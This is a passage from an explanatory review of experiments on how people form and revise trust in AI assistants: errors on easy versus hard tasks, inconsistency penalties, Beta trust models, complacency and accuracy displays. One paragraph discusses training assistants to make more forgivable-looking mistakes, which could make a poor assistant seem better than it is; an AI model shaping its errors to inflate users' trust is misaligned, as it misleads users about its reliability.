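By the end, neither group thought the AI was much better at easy problems than at hard ones. The main difference was that the black-box group had a lower opinion of it on the easy problems, where both groups expected people to get about 70% right. That alone could explain why fewer of them gave it those problems. The effect on over-adoption remained after the researchers controlled for beliefs before practice, but the lower beliefs after practice could still have contributed to it. If general pessimism is the reason, a neutral presentation would also discourage people from using an AI for tasks at which it really is better.

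### Mistakes that a person would not make

One wrong answer can also seem more forgivable than another to the same question. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to the closest one on a stored list and shows the staff-checked answer to that question. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. One parent who asked for the best car seat got advice on where in the car to install one, and another who asked the same thing got advice on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

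The researchers found five pairs of real answers like these. Parents had given both answers in each pair the same low median rating for usefulness, but thought a reasonable person was more likely to misunderstand the question in one of the two ways. They then showed 905 parents and prospective parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw the more reasonable mistakes, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones.

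Both groups lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy after the mistakes, but those who saw the less reasonable mistakes lowered theirs by 80% more, and their trust fell by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who did not already know the website, 49% chose Dewey after the more reasonable mistakes and 39% after the less reasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.4% (about 15 people) and 0.9% (about four people) used it, respectively. Because so few people used it, the choice of link is the more reliable result.

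The answers may not have been equally useless. In all five pairs, the more reasonable answer had a higher average usefulness rating, by 0.14 to 0.57 on a five-point scale. None of these differences was statistically significant by itself, and the researchers adjusted for usefulness in their analysis, so differences in usefulness probably account for only part of the effect.

Both groups judged the same chatbot, so at least one group's average estimate of its accuracy was wrong. Both may still have reasoned well from what they saw. A person who answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food is probably not listening, and participants had no way to know that Dewey's matching works differently. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that most of Dewey's answers are useful despite its odd mistakes. This shows that a good chatbot can make odd mistakes, but not that good and bad chatbots make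 them equally often.

In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggested that developers could account for these reactions in training, because some mistakes damage trust more than others. An assistant trained this way might keep more users without being right more often. That would help people who would otherwise give up on a good assistant, but it could also make a poor one look better than it is.

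### An experiment with little sign of the effect

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether failures on easy tasks also reduce people's willingness to use an AI. In the study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

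For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Participants whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. For someone indifferent to risk, a 60% chance of winning 50 cents is worth 30 cents.

More errors lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But people who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid only about 1 cent less than those who had seen errors on hard ones. This difference was not statistically significant, and it did not grow with more errors.

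The experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of about 5 cents, but going from one error to five lowered bids by only 6 cents. The 95% interval for the effect of easy errors runs from roughly −1 to 3 cents. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, or with one as large as that of two additional errors, which lowered bids by 2 or 3 cents.

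Bids are also an insensitive measure of belief. Participants who had just seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid an average of 27 cents, which implies a 54% chance of success. Bids after five errors imply a 42% chance, so the inferred belief fell by only 12 points when the success rate participants saw fell by 40. Participants may have bid low because they doubted their ability to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, as the task required, or because they disliked the risk of losing money.

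Before and after the experiment, participants also answered general questions about how useful AI is to them, such as whether it increases their productivity. These answers did fall significantly more after easy errors than after hard ones. This is weak evidence because it comes from a one-sided test on a secondary measure, but it agrees with the mathematics experiments, which also measured opinions. Failures on easy tasks may change what people think of AI without changing how much they will pay to use it.

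### Why complete records may differ from single failures

The two sets of experiments also tested different things. In the mathematics experiment, people saw a single result, a failure on either an easy problem or a hard one. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw the tool attempt the same ten diagrams. A tool that made its three errors on easy diagrams had therefore succeeded on all the hard ones, and a user who projects should give it a lot of credit for those successes.

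To see how much this matters, suppose the trainee attempts five easy tasks and five hard ones. The probabilities that the trainee is strong are as follows.

| Errors in ten tasks | All errors on easy tasks | All errors on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 99% |
| Three | 44% | 64% |
| Five | 1% | 2% |

Whether the errors fall on easy or hard tasks matters only when the firm is still unsure about the trainee after counting them. If people judged the diagram tool exactly as the firm judges the trainee, and bid according to the chance of success on an even mix of new tasks, easy errors would lower the average bid by about 1 cent. The experiment found the same difference, but the match is a coincidence because the trainee's success rates are invented. In the Rasch model, the simplest standard model of test scores, only the number of right answers matters for estimating ability when everyone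 attempts the same questions.

So the small difference in bids is not evidence against human projection. A user can reasonably react more strongly to one easy failure than to one hard failure, but react about equally to two complete records with the same number of errors. In ordinary use, people are more likely to be reacting to a single failure, because they choose their own tasks and may see an easy failure before any hard successes.

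The average bid could also hide what people had learned. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams and succeeded on complex ones might bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones. Even large changes like these would cancel out in the average, but comparing bids for the two types of diagram would reveal them.

The type of task may also have mattered. Adults got more than 90% of the easy mathematics questions right and fewer than a quarter of the hard ones, whereas the diagrams ranged only from three boxes to seven, some with an extra fork. When the tool made five errors, the "easy" and "hard" halves met in the middle of that range, so errors on the easy half may not have seemed much worse than errors on the hard half.

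People may also have become used to AI failing at simple things since the mathematics experiments of 2023. In the diagram experiment, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less after five errors on easy tasks than after five on hard ones, while other participants did not. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis that corrected for multiple comparisons, and it needs a separate test.

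### Expected patterns and clear patterns

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing *alignment* from *clarity*. An assistant's behaviour is aligned if its successes and failures fit what the user expected beforehand. It is clear if the user can be confident about what the assistant can and can't do. Alignment makes clarity easier because the user needs fewer examples, but an unexpected pattern can also become clear if it is simple or the user has enough experience. For example, people find a pocket calculator predictable even though it multiplies far better than any person and can't hold a conversation.

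In the diagram experiment, errors on easy diagrams went against expectations, but this pattern was about as easy to see as errors on hard diagrams. The tool worked through the diagrams roughly in order of complexity, or in reverse order, so its errors clustered at one end of the sequence. If users care mainly about how clear the pattern is, the two patterns should affect their bids similarly. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the pattern was about equally clear in every condition.

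Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary both. The tool's errors could depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in the labels, or occur at random. Some participants could also receive a description of the pattern. The researchers expect that an obscure pattern would reduce reliance more than an unexpected one. The assembly-line game described earlier offers some support for this, because its players earned more when a simple rule described the AI's errors. But earnings measure how well people used the AI, and people might lose trust in an erratic assistant even if they use it as well as possible.

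## Whether inconsistency lowers trust beyond the errors themselves

Users could lose trust in an erratic assistant because it makes errors, or because they can't predict when it will make them. There is good evidence that errors lower trust. It is less clear whether there is also an *inconsistency penalty*, a further loss of trust when errors are irregular but no more frequent.

Suppose two assistants each get 80 of 100 leases right. One fails on the 20 leases with handwritten amendments, and the other fails on 20 leases that have nothing in common. A lawyer would be wrong to conclude that the second assistant gets fewer leases right, but can reasonably be less willing to depend on it, because with the first they could keep back the leases with handwritten amendments and hand over the rest. Penalizing an assistant for inconsistency, beyond its errors, would therefore be a mistake when judging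 its capability, but it could be sensible when deciding how much to trust it.

### How to isolate the penalty

An experiment could show two groups of people the same sequence of successes and failures on the same mix of leases. In one group, every failure would fall on a lease with a handwritten amendment, while in the other, those leases would be scattered among the successes and failures. The sequence should be the same because recent failures may lower trust more than old ones. The failed leases should also be equally hard for both groups, since failures on easy tasks can lower trust more. Participants should only watch at this stage. If they could correct the assistant, those who saw the regular pattern would get better results as well as a more predictable assistant.

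The researchers would then ask participants how many of the next 100 leases they expected the assistant to get right, and how willing they were to rely on it for each kind of lease. If the group that saw irregular failures gave a lower number, the irregularity would have distorted their estimate of the assistant's reliability. If both groups gave the same number but differed in willingness, participants would be responding to how predictable the failures were.

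### The Beta model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, adapt the Beta–Bernoulli model to predict how much people say they trust a machine. Trust is still *a* / (*a* + *b*), but the amount a success adds to *a* differs from the amount a failure adds to *b*. In one of their examples, a success adds 20 and a failure adds 50, so a failure counts two and a half times as much. Researchers call this extra weight *negativity bias*. Bayes' rule gives successes and failures the same weight if the success rate is fixed and the user sees every result correctly.

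The table shows what happens when successes and failures alternate, for a user who starts with *a* and *b* both at 50.

| Results so far | Trust if failures weigh 50 and successes 20 | Trust if both weigh 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One success | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| One success, one failure | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Five of each | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Ten of each | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Very many of each | 0.29 | 0.50 |

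With equal weights, each failure cancels the success before it. With negativity bias, trust falls even though the assistant succeeds as often as it fails. In the long run it settles at

*r* / (*r* + *k*(1 − *r*))

where *r* is the assistant's reliability and *k* is the weight of a failure divided by the weight of a success. If *k* is 2.5, trust in an assistant that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.78.

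The model has no inconsistency penalty, although this decline resembles one. Trust depends only on the number of successes and failures, so five of each result in a trust level of 0.33, whatever their order.

However, negativity bias could create a penalty if users track different kinds of task separately. Suppose an assistant always finds notice periods and always misreads break clauses. A lawyer who tracks the two separately will eventually have trust of nearly 1 for notice periods and nearly 0 for break clauses, averaging 0.50. If the same number of failures were spread randomly over both kinds, trust would settle at 0.29 for each. The irregular failures would lower average trust even if the lawyer didn't dislike irregularity itself.

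Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who watched for threats with the help of four simulated drones. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that to predict the others. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most people, the best-fitting weights were higher for failures than for successes.

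### How much more a failure counts

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 participants did an image-recognition task and rated their trust in the automated aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, depending on whether the participant's own answers were right, and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9 points. With the participant's own answers held constant, wrong recommendations changed trust about three times as much as correct ones.

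The researchers count this result as support for the view that failures have a stronger influence than successes. But even without negativity bias, a failure should move a high estimate further than a success does. If the estimate is 75%, a failure should move it three times as far. Estimates near 75% would have been reasonable, since the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

The final level of trust is a better test. Average ratings at the end were 57, 74 and 82 for the three levels of reliability. If these were estimates of the success rate, they were all too low, and the long-run formula would put *k* between about 1.4 and 2.0. This suggests some negativity bias, but less than in Guo and Yang's example. The evidence isn't strong, because trust may not have settled after 40 trials and a trust rating of 57 doesn't necessarily mean an expected success rate of 57%.

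The consequences of a failure also mattered. When participants first chose the right image and the aid then recommended the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 if it was right. This could be another reason inconsistency lowers trust beyond the errors themselves. Users can prepare for errors that follow a pattern, so fewer of those errors should cause harm, and each may then lower trust less.

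### Expectations and the order of results

In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), Cooper and colleagues had participants try to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI, with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their performance equally whether it came with the question or after they had made a first judgement. The researchers' computational model indicated that participants' willingness to agree with the AI depended on how much they trusted it, which changed based on how capable they expected it to be.

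If trust follows a rule with fixed learning rates, like those described earlier, the order of results can matter. The next table compares the Beta model with such a rule, whose learning rate is 0.10 after a success and 0.25 after a failure. The rule is an illustration and isn't the model fitted to the deepfake data. Trust starts at 0.50 in both columns.

| Order of five successes and five failures | Beta model | Fixed learning rates |
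|---|---|---|
| Successes, then failures | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Alternating, starting with a success | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Failures, then successes | 0.33 | 0.48 |

With fixed learning rates, final trust is lowest when the failures come last, highest when they come first, and in between when successes and failures alternate. Researchers who compared an erratic assistant with one whose failures all came early could therefore mistake this recency effect for an inconsistency penalty. Neither model allows for a user who notices strict alternation and can then predict every result.

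### Types of user

Average ratings hide large differences between people. Guo and Yang divided their participants into three types. Trust ratings from "Bayesian decision makers" followed the assistant's results and gradually settled, those from "oscillators" swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported very little trust throughout. The label "Bayesian" is not quite accurate, because failures can count for more in the model that defines this type than Bayes' rule allows.

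Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people using an automated threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of the technology, and they were the least likely to follow the detector without checking. Oscillators scored higher on traits such as extraversion and positive mood. The types differed on seven of the 28 characteristics measured, when chance alone would produce one or two differences.

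Guo and Yang classified users as oscillators partly because the model predicted their ratings badly, so the label doesn't show that these users mind inconsistency most. Oscillators might be reacting strongly to the latest result, looking for patterns in the failures, or moving the slider carelessly. Neither study compared regular failures with irregular ones, so we can't tell from them which type of user, if any, loses extra trust when failures are irregular.

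### Predictable and unpredictable errors

In the experiment closest to the ideal one, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, had 30 people play a video game in which they defended cities from falling missiles. Software agents helped with the aiming, but only the player could fire or take over the aiming at any time. Some agents were biased in a constant direction, such as above and to the right of the target, with a little random variation. Others made random errors with no constant bias. The researchers matched the agents in simulations without a player, so that one predictable and one unpredictable agent each hit about 70% of the missiles, and another such pair each hit about 30%.

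Players trusted and relied on the predictable agents more. *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of this research, measured trust by having players rate a single statement, "I can trust the agent", from 1 to 11 after each 90-second round.

This supports an inconsistency penalty but doesn't isolate it, because players also performed better with the predictable agents and found the task less demanding. The agents were equally good alone, but a player who knows that an agent always aims too high can correct for it by aiming a little lower. Players may have rated the predictable agents higher because they hit more missiles with them. The two explanations often go together in practice, since the main advantage of predictable errors is that users can work around them. To separate them, the researchers could have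 asked people to rate the agents after watching them play alone.

### Recovery after confident errors

Errors can also be irregular because they contradict the assistant's own signals, such as its stated confidence. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied such errors with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 invented questions, along with its percentage confidence in each answer. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth.

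The AI shown to the control group was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. No answer with confidence above 55% was wrong. Another group saw ten questions answered in the same way, then five wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. After the five errors, this group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group.

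Bets recovered slowly. On the last 20 questions, people who had seen the five confident errors still bet 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8 in the control group, even though they judged the answers almost as well (90% correct compared with 92%). A single confident error had a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant, and nine errors lowered bets no more than five did.

The bets probably reflect caution more than belief. Participants won or lost the amount they bet, so to maximise expected earnings, they should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought their judgement was more likely right than wrong. The lower bets cost them money even after they had relearned how to read the AI's confidence. But the session took less than seven minutes on average, so the experiment can't show whether such caution lasts for days.

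People who saw the confident errors also saw more errors in total, so they may have bet less because of the number of errors. A third group saw five right answers with only 10% to 40% confidence in place of the five confident errors. This group saw slightly fewer errors on average than the control group, yet it bet significantly less. The drop was smaller than after confident errors, but extra errors can't explain it. Misleading confidence levels apparently made people less willing to bet even when the answers were right.

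That is some of the best evidence that unpredictability has a harmful effect of its own. It doesn't quite show that inconsistency lowers trust, though, because participants bet on their own judgements and could also win by correctly calling an answer wrong. The misleading signals probably made many of them lose several bets in a row, which might make anyone more careful.

When confident errors occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that subject and 0.5 cents on the other. A short run of failures can therefore lower trust in parts of the assistant's work where nothing has gone wrong.

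### Inconsistent answers in AI-assisted learning

Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy (2026), in *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, asked people about inconsistency directly. Thirty-one graduate students answered 16 verbal-reasoning questions with the help of a chatbot whose replies the researchers secretly supplied from a script. The script used four styles for four questions each: short bullet points with emoji, several paragraphs of explanation, a poorly organised list, and vague hints. The researchers varied the style and clarity of the replies, but not whether they were factually correct.

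Students who said afterwards that they had noticed more inconsistency also reported more damage to their trust. The rank correlation was ρ = 0.617, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the students rank in the same order on both measures. With 31 students, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

A correlation between two self-reports is weak evidence that one caused the other. A student who disliked the chatbot for any reason might give it bad marks on both questions, and one who had stopped trusting it might have started looking for inconsistencies. The wording of the trust question also almost guaranteed some correlation. Students had to say whether "inconsistencies in the AI's responses" had affected their trust, and those who had noticed none could hardly say yes.

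Every student also saw the same four styles in equal amounts. The correlation therefore compares students who noticed or remembered different amounts of inconsistency, and can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had been consistent. Some styles were also less helpful than others. Of the 29 students who chose which features had affected their comprehension, 86% picked unstructured replies and 72% ambiguous replies, but only 48% picked inconsistent replies. A fairer test would randomly assign some students to a single style throughout and others to a mixture, with each style equally common in both groups.

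Reported damage to trust was not significantly correlated with students' accuracy on the questions (ρ = 0.125). Srinivasaprasad and colleagues conclude that trust can suffer while performance is unaffected, and they describe this as miscalibration. But the sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation (the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.5). More importantly, the correlation uses the students' own accuracy, whereas whether their trust was calibrated depends on how good the chatbot's help was. A strong student could rightly distrust a vague hint and still answer correctly.

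### When variable reliability keeps people watchful

Lower trust can be useful. People who trust an automated system too much may stop checking it, which researchers call complacency. Variable performance might prevent this.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

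*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 adults. The system caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions at the high level and 9 of 16 at the low level. The alternating system therefore caught 72% overall, the average of the two constant systems. People with the alternating system soon noticed more than 80% of its failures, while detection remained low in the constant group. Whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference, which suggests that people became complacent because the system was unchanging, even when it missed nearly half of the malfunctions.

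This study comes closer than the trust studies to holding the error rate constant while changing the pattern of errors. But it measured how well people noticed failures, not how much they trusted the system, so the variable group may have been more alert without trusting it less. Individual failures came at unpredictable times for everyone, and the variable group differed only in that its failure rate changed from one block to the next, as it might for an assistant whose provider keeps updating it.

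The benefit of extra checking could be large where errors are easy to miss. Suppose two assistants each get the notice period right in 90 of 100 leases, and a lawyer catches three of the steady assistant's ten errors but eight of the variable one's. Seven wrong notice periods reach clients in the first case and two in the second. However, the lawyer spends more time checking the variable assistant's work and might give up on it altogether.

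The advantage also depends on what else people are doing. In the 1993 experiments, when people only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied. Complacency seems to arise when other work competes for attention, which is when people are most likely to hand a task to an assistant. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

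## Calibrated trust in assistants in use

A user's trust is calibrated when it matches the assistant's reliability at the task in hand. Willingness to depend on an assistant has no natural unit, so calibration is easiest to define using the user's estimate of the assistant's chance of success. If *b* is that estimate for one kind of task and *q* is the assistant's actual success rate, trust is calibrated when *b* = *q* for every kind of task the user might give it. A weaker condition is that *b* and *q* have the same average over all the user's tasks, but a user can meet it while overestimating the assistant on some tasks and underestimating it on others, and so give it the wrong work.

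In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish several ways trust can fail to match what an automated system can do. Poor *calibration*, in their terms, means trust is too high or too low. Poor *resolution* means large differences in capability make only small differences to trust. Trust has low *functional specificity* if it attaches to the whole system instead of particular functions, and low *temporal specificity* if it follows only long-term changes in performance. A user can estimate an inconsistent assistant's overall capability accurately and still have trust with poor resolution or low specificity.

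### Right on average or right task by task

Suppose an assistant succeeds at 30%, 60% and 90% of three equally common kinds of task, the rates that Biswas and colleagues used in their experiment. Working alone, the user succeeds at 50% of each kind. They hand over a kind of task if they think the assistant would do better at it. The table shows the results for users with different beliefs.

| Estimates for the three kinds | Average estimate | Kinds handed over | Overall success |
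|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | All three | 60% |
| 30%, 60%, 90% | 60% | Second and third | 67% |
| 90%, 60%, 30% | 60% | First and second | 47% |
| 45%, 45%, 45% | 45% | None | 50% |
| 40%, 55%, 70% | 55% | Second and third | 67% |

Three of these users are right about the average rate. The one who believes it is 60% for every task gains ten percentage points from the assistant. The one who knows the rate for each kind of task gains almost seven points more by doing the first kind without the assistant. The one who has the rates backwards would do better without the assistant at all. A user could make this mistake by assuming that the tasks people find hard are also hard for the assistant, if the opposite is true.

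The value of knowing each rate depends on how well the user does alone. If the user's own success rate were 20%, the assistant would be better at everything, and knowing the average would be enough. If it were 75%, a user who knew only the average would do all the work alone and succeed at 75% of it. A user who knew each rate would give the assistant the third kind and reach 80%. Users therefore also need a fair idea of their own ability.

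How people use an assistant affects when they have to judge its reliability. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts decision support, where people can decide case by case whether to trust the system, with delegation, where they have to trust or reject it as a whole. A lawyer who reads each clause summary before using it can look for signs of error in that summary, but one who asks an assistant to sort a thousand leases overnight has to rely on what they already know about the assistant.

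### How researchers measure the match

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, typically by varying how good a system is and recording how much people rely on it. This can miss users' wrong estimates of the system's ability. The last user in the table has wrong estimates for every kind of task but relies on the assistant exactly as a perfectly informed user would, because each estimate falls on the correct side of 50%. If the user's own success rate rose to 58%, these estimates would lead them to wrongly do the second kind of task themselves.

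A more direct measure is to have users estimate the assistant's success rate on each kind of task, then average the squared gaps between *b* and *q*. This gives 0.06 for the user who believes 60% everywhere, 0.24 for the one who has the rates reversed and 0.02 for the last user, but the method needs enough attempts at each kind of task to establish the assistant's true rates.

Measures of reliance are more informative if they separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did this with visual reasoning puzzles. Accuracy was 24.6% for people working alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% for people who saw an AI's answers. People agreed with the AI when it was right far more often than they found the right answer when it was wrong. Explanations, heatmaps and stated probabilities produced no detectable further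 gain in accuracy. The low rate of correcting the AI's mistakes isn't clear evidence of too much trust, because people who can solve only a quarter of the puzzles will seldom find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Following the AI may have been their best option.

### What experiments supply and ordinary use lacks

In most experiments on updating, researchers controlled how the assistant behaved, used tasks with known answers and told people immediately whether the assistant was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested what happens without that feedback. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth discussion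 showed how much that record affected participants.

When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they adopted the assistant's position 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, so users who know their subject should catch more errors on their own.

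Ordinary use falls between these two conditions. A faulty program may crash at once, but a lawyer may not discover a wrong notice period in a lease until the tenant tries to leave two years later. By then the provider has probably replaced the model, so the lawyer learns about an old version. Users are also more likely to discover errors that cause trouble than harmless ones.

Users also lack much of the background that helps them judge a colleague. Drawing on a workshop of 70 researchers, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that AI systems have no equivalent of the reputations, role expectations and accountability that put a person's mistakes in context. If an experienced conveyancer misreads a lease, the lawyer can weigh the mistake against years of references and a professional qualification, but an assistant's mistake is harder to interpret.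 The argument is based on other research, not an experiment. Assistants do have reputations of a sort, but a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it performs one kind of task.

### What early adopters did

Joy, Ammari and Sheehan (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, interviewed nine people who had paid for new AI assistants. Six had the Rabbit R1, a pocket device whose maker advertised that it could order food and book rides. Others used the Humane AI Pin, a wearable device, or subscription services such as Ohai, which manages calendars, and Docus, which answers medical questions.

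The researchers describe three kinds of uncertainty. Functional uncertainty concerns what the assistant can do. One R1 owner expected it to order a pizza based on past orders, but found that even advertised features failed. Interactional uncertainty concerns how to ask, and the same owner struggled to word requests for jokes and stories in ways that produced answers worth hearing. Social uncertainty concerns whether the assistant is a tool or a companion, and arose partly because the devices did not retain earlier conversations.

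Some of these users gave up. One returned the AI Pin because it was awkward to use, and the R1 owner who had wanted pizza talked about joining a class action lawsuit. Others found a narrow task the device could do. A nurse used the R1 only to record notes, passed the recordings to ChatGPT for summarising, and reported saving a lot of time on patient charts.

The nurse had in effect replaced one estimate for the whole device with a separate estimate for each function. That seems a better response than abandoning it, but the interviews can't show that those who gave up had overreacted. If a device fails at the job someone bought it for, they are right to expect little of it at that job. Nine interviews are also too few to show how common either response is, and these early devices were much less capable than current assistants.

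### Stating the accuracy beforehand

The simplest remedy for inflated expectations is to tell users in advance how often the assistant succeeds. A user might expect a 90% success rate, and give that expectation as much weight as ten observed results, when the true rate is 60%. Even if they followed Bayes' rule perfectly, they would need about 50 results to get within five points of the true rate. A user who believed an accurate figure from the start would avoid both the delay and the disappointment.

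Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested this with a tool that highlighted meeting requests in emails. In preliminary tests, people expected it to be about 75% accurate, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint. In the first study, which had 116 participants after exclusions, those who saw a gauge showing 50% expected an accuracy about 12 percentage points lower than those who didn't. Their estimates were still above 50%, so they gave the figure only partial weight, as people did in the experiment with photographs of faces.

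In the second study, 325 people used the tool on 20 emails. Both versions of the tool were right half the time, but one version's errors were mostly missed requests, while the other's were mostly highlighted sentences that weren't requests. People rated the version that missed requests about 13 percentage points less accurate, perhaps because a missed request meant more work than a false alarm. Besides the gauge, the study tested two other kinds of preparation: examples of the tool's decisions and a slider that adjusted its sensitivity. Together, the three raised acceptance from 4.6 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, but only for the version that missed requests. The gauge alone had a weaker effect, based on just 16 people. None of this preparation made people more accurate at handling the emails.

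A single accuracy figure can also make users' results worse, even when it is correct. In the three-task example, telling users that the assistant is right 60% of the time helps someone who believed it was right 45% of the time and did everything alone. But another user had learned to do the first kind of task themselves, because the assistant is weakest there. If the figure persuades that user to hand over those tasks too, their overall accuracy falls from 67% to 60%.

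### Showing where the assistant is strong or weak

More specific information could help users who apply one estimate to every task because they can't see which tasks differ. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared a single overall accuracy figure with two more specific ones. In the experiment, 272 people used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. All but a control group saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, while others also saw the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its overall accuracy along with its accuracy for similar individuals.

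To calculate the AI's accuracy for similar individuals, the researchers trained a second program to predict the AI's errors and used it to sort people into groups. This program was only moderately accurate, at 66% compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers chose the 40 test cases so that the accuracy figure for similar individuals was usefully low (below 80%) for four of the AI's eight errors and misleadingly high for the other four.

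The next table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with when they saw only its prediction. The values are calculated from the researchers' regressions, and a value of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Information shown | AI right | AI wrong, with a low specific figure | AI wrong, with a high specific figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
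| Confidence in this prediction | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure seems to have made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, although only the increase for right predictions was statistically significant. The two specific figures helped people tell good predictions from bad ones when the figures were informative, and misled them when they weren't. People who saw the AI's confidence scored 82.5% on average, and those who saw its accuracy for similar individuals scored 81.5%, compared with 78.0% for the control group. Following every prediction would have given a score of exactly 80%.

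Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing participants the accuracy for similar individuals led to slightly better-calibrated trust than showing them confidence, but the differences between the two groups were not significant. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have helped them judge how reliable the figures were.

A general-purpose assistant would be harder to label. The second program learned from tens of thousands of cases with known answers, all described by the same few attributes. Requests to an assistant don't share a fixed set of attributes, and a provider that sorts them badly will show misleading figures. A lawyer who sees that an assistant gets 90% of contract questions right may not realise that it gets most questions about farm tenancies wrong.

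### A running record of success

Users could rely on a record of an assistant's past results instead of their memory. Because the record gives every result the same weight, it should help users who overreact to the latest result or underreact to the whole series. Dividing it by domain would also stop them from applying results from one domain to another. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing users, as they work, where an AI has succeeded and failed in each domain. The study didn't test such a display, but it shows how much people can learn by keeping track themselves.

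The study followed 23 experienced quiz players through 24 games with 16 AI agents. The agents had uninformative nicknames, and players knew nothing about them at first. In one part of each game, an agent could answer without asking the team, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and a chance to reply. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. In the other part, the team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers, and then chose a final answer.

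When the two agents disagreed, teams got better at picking the right answer, going from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent. But an agent that repeated a team's mistake had a strong influence. When one did so and the other was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

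Muting was less precise. It gained points for eight of the nine teams, and together they captured 79% of the gain available with perfect foresight, but 73% of decisions to mute came later than the ideal moment. Some delay is unavoidable, although Gor and colleagues present it as a failure of calibration. The ideal moment is often before an agent's first costly mistake, and a team that is learning from results has no reason to mute an agent before seeing any. A record from earlier games might shorten the delay.

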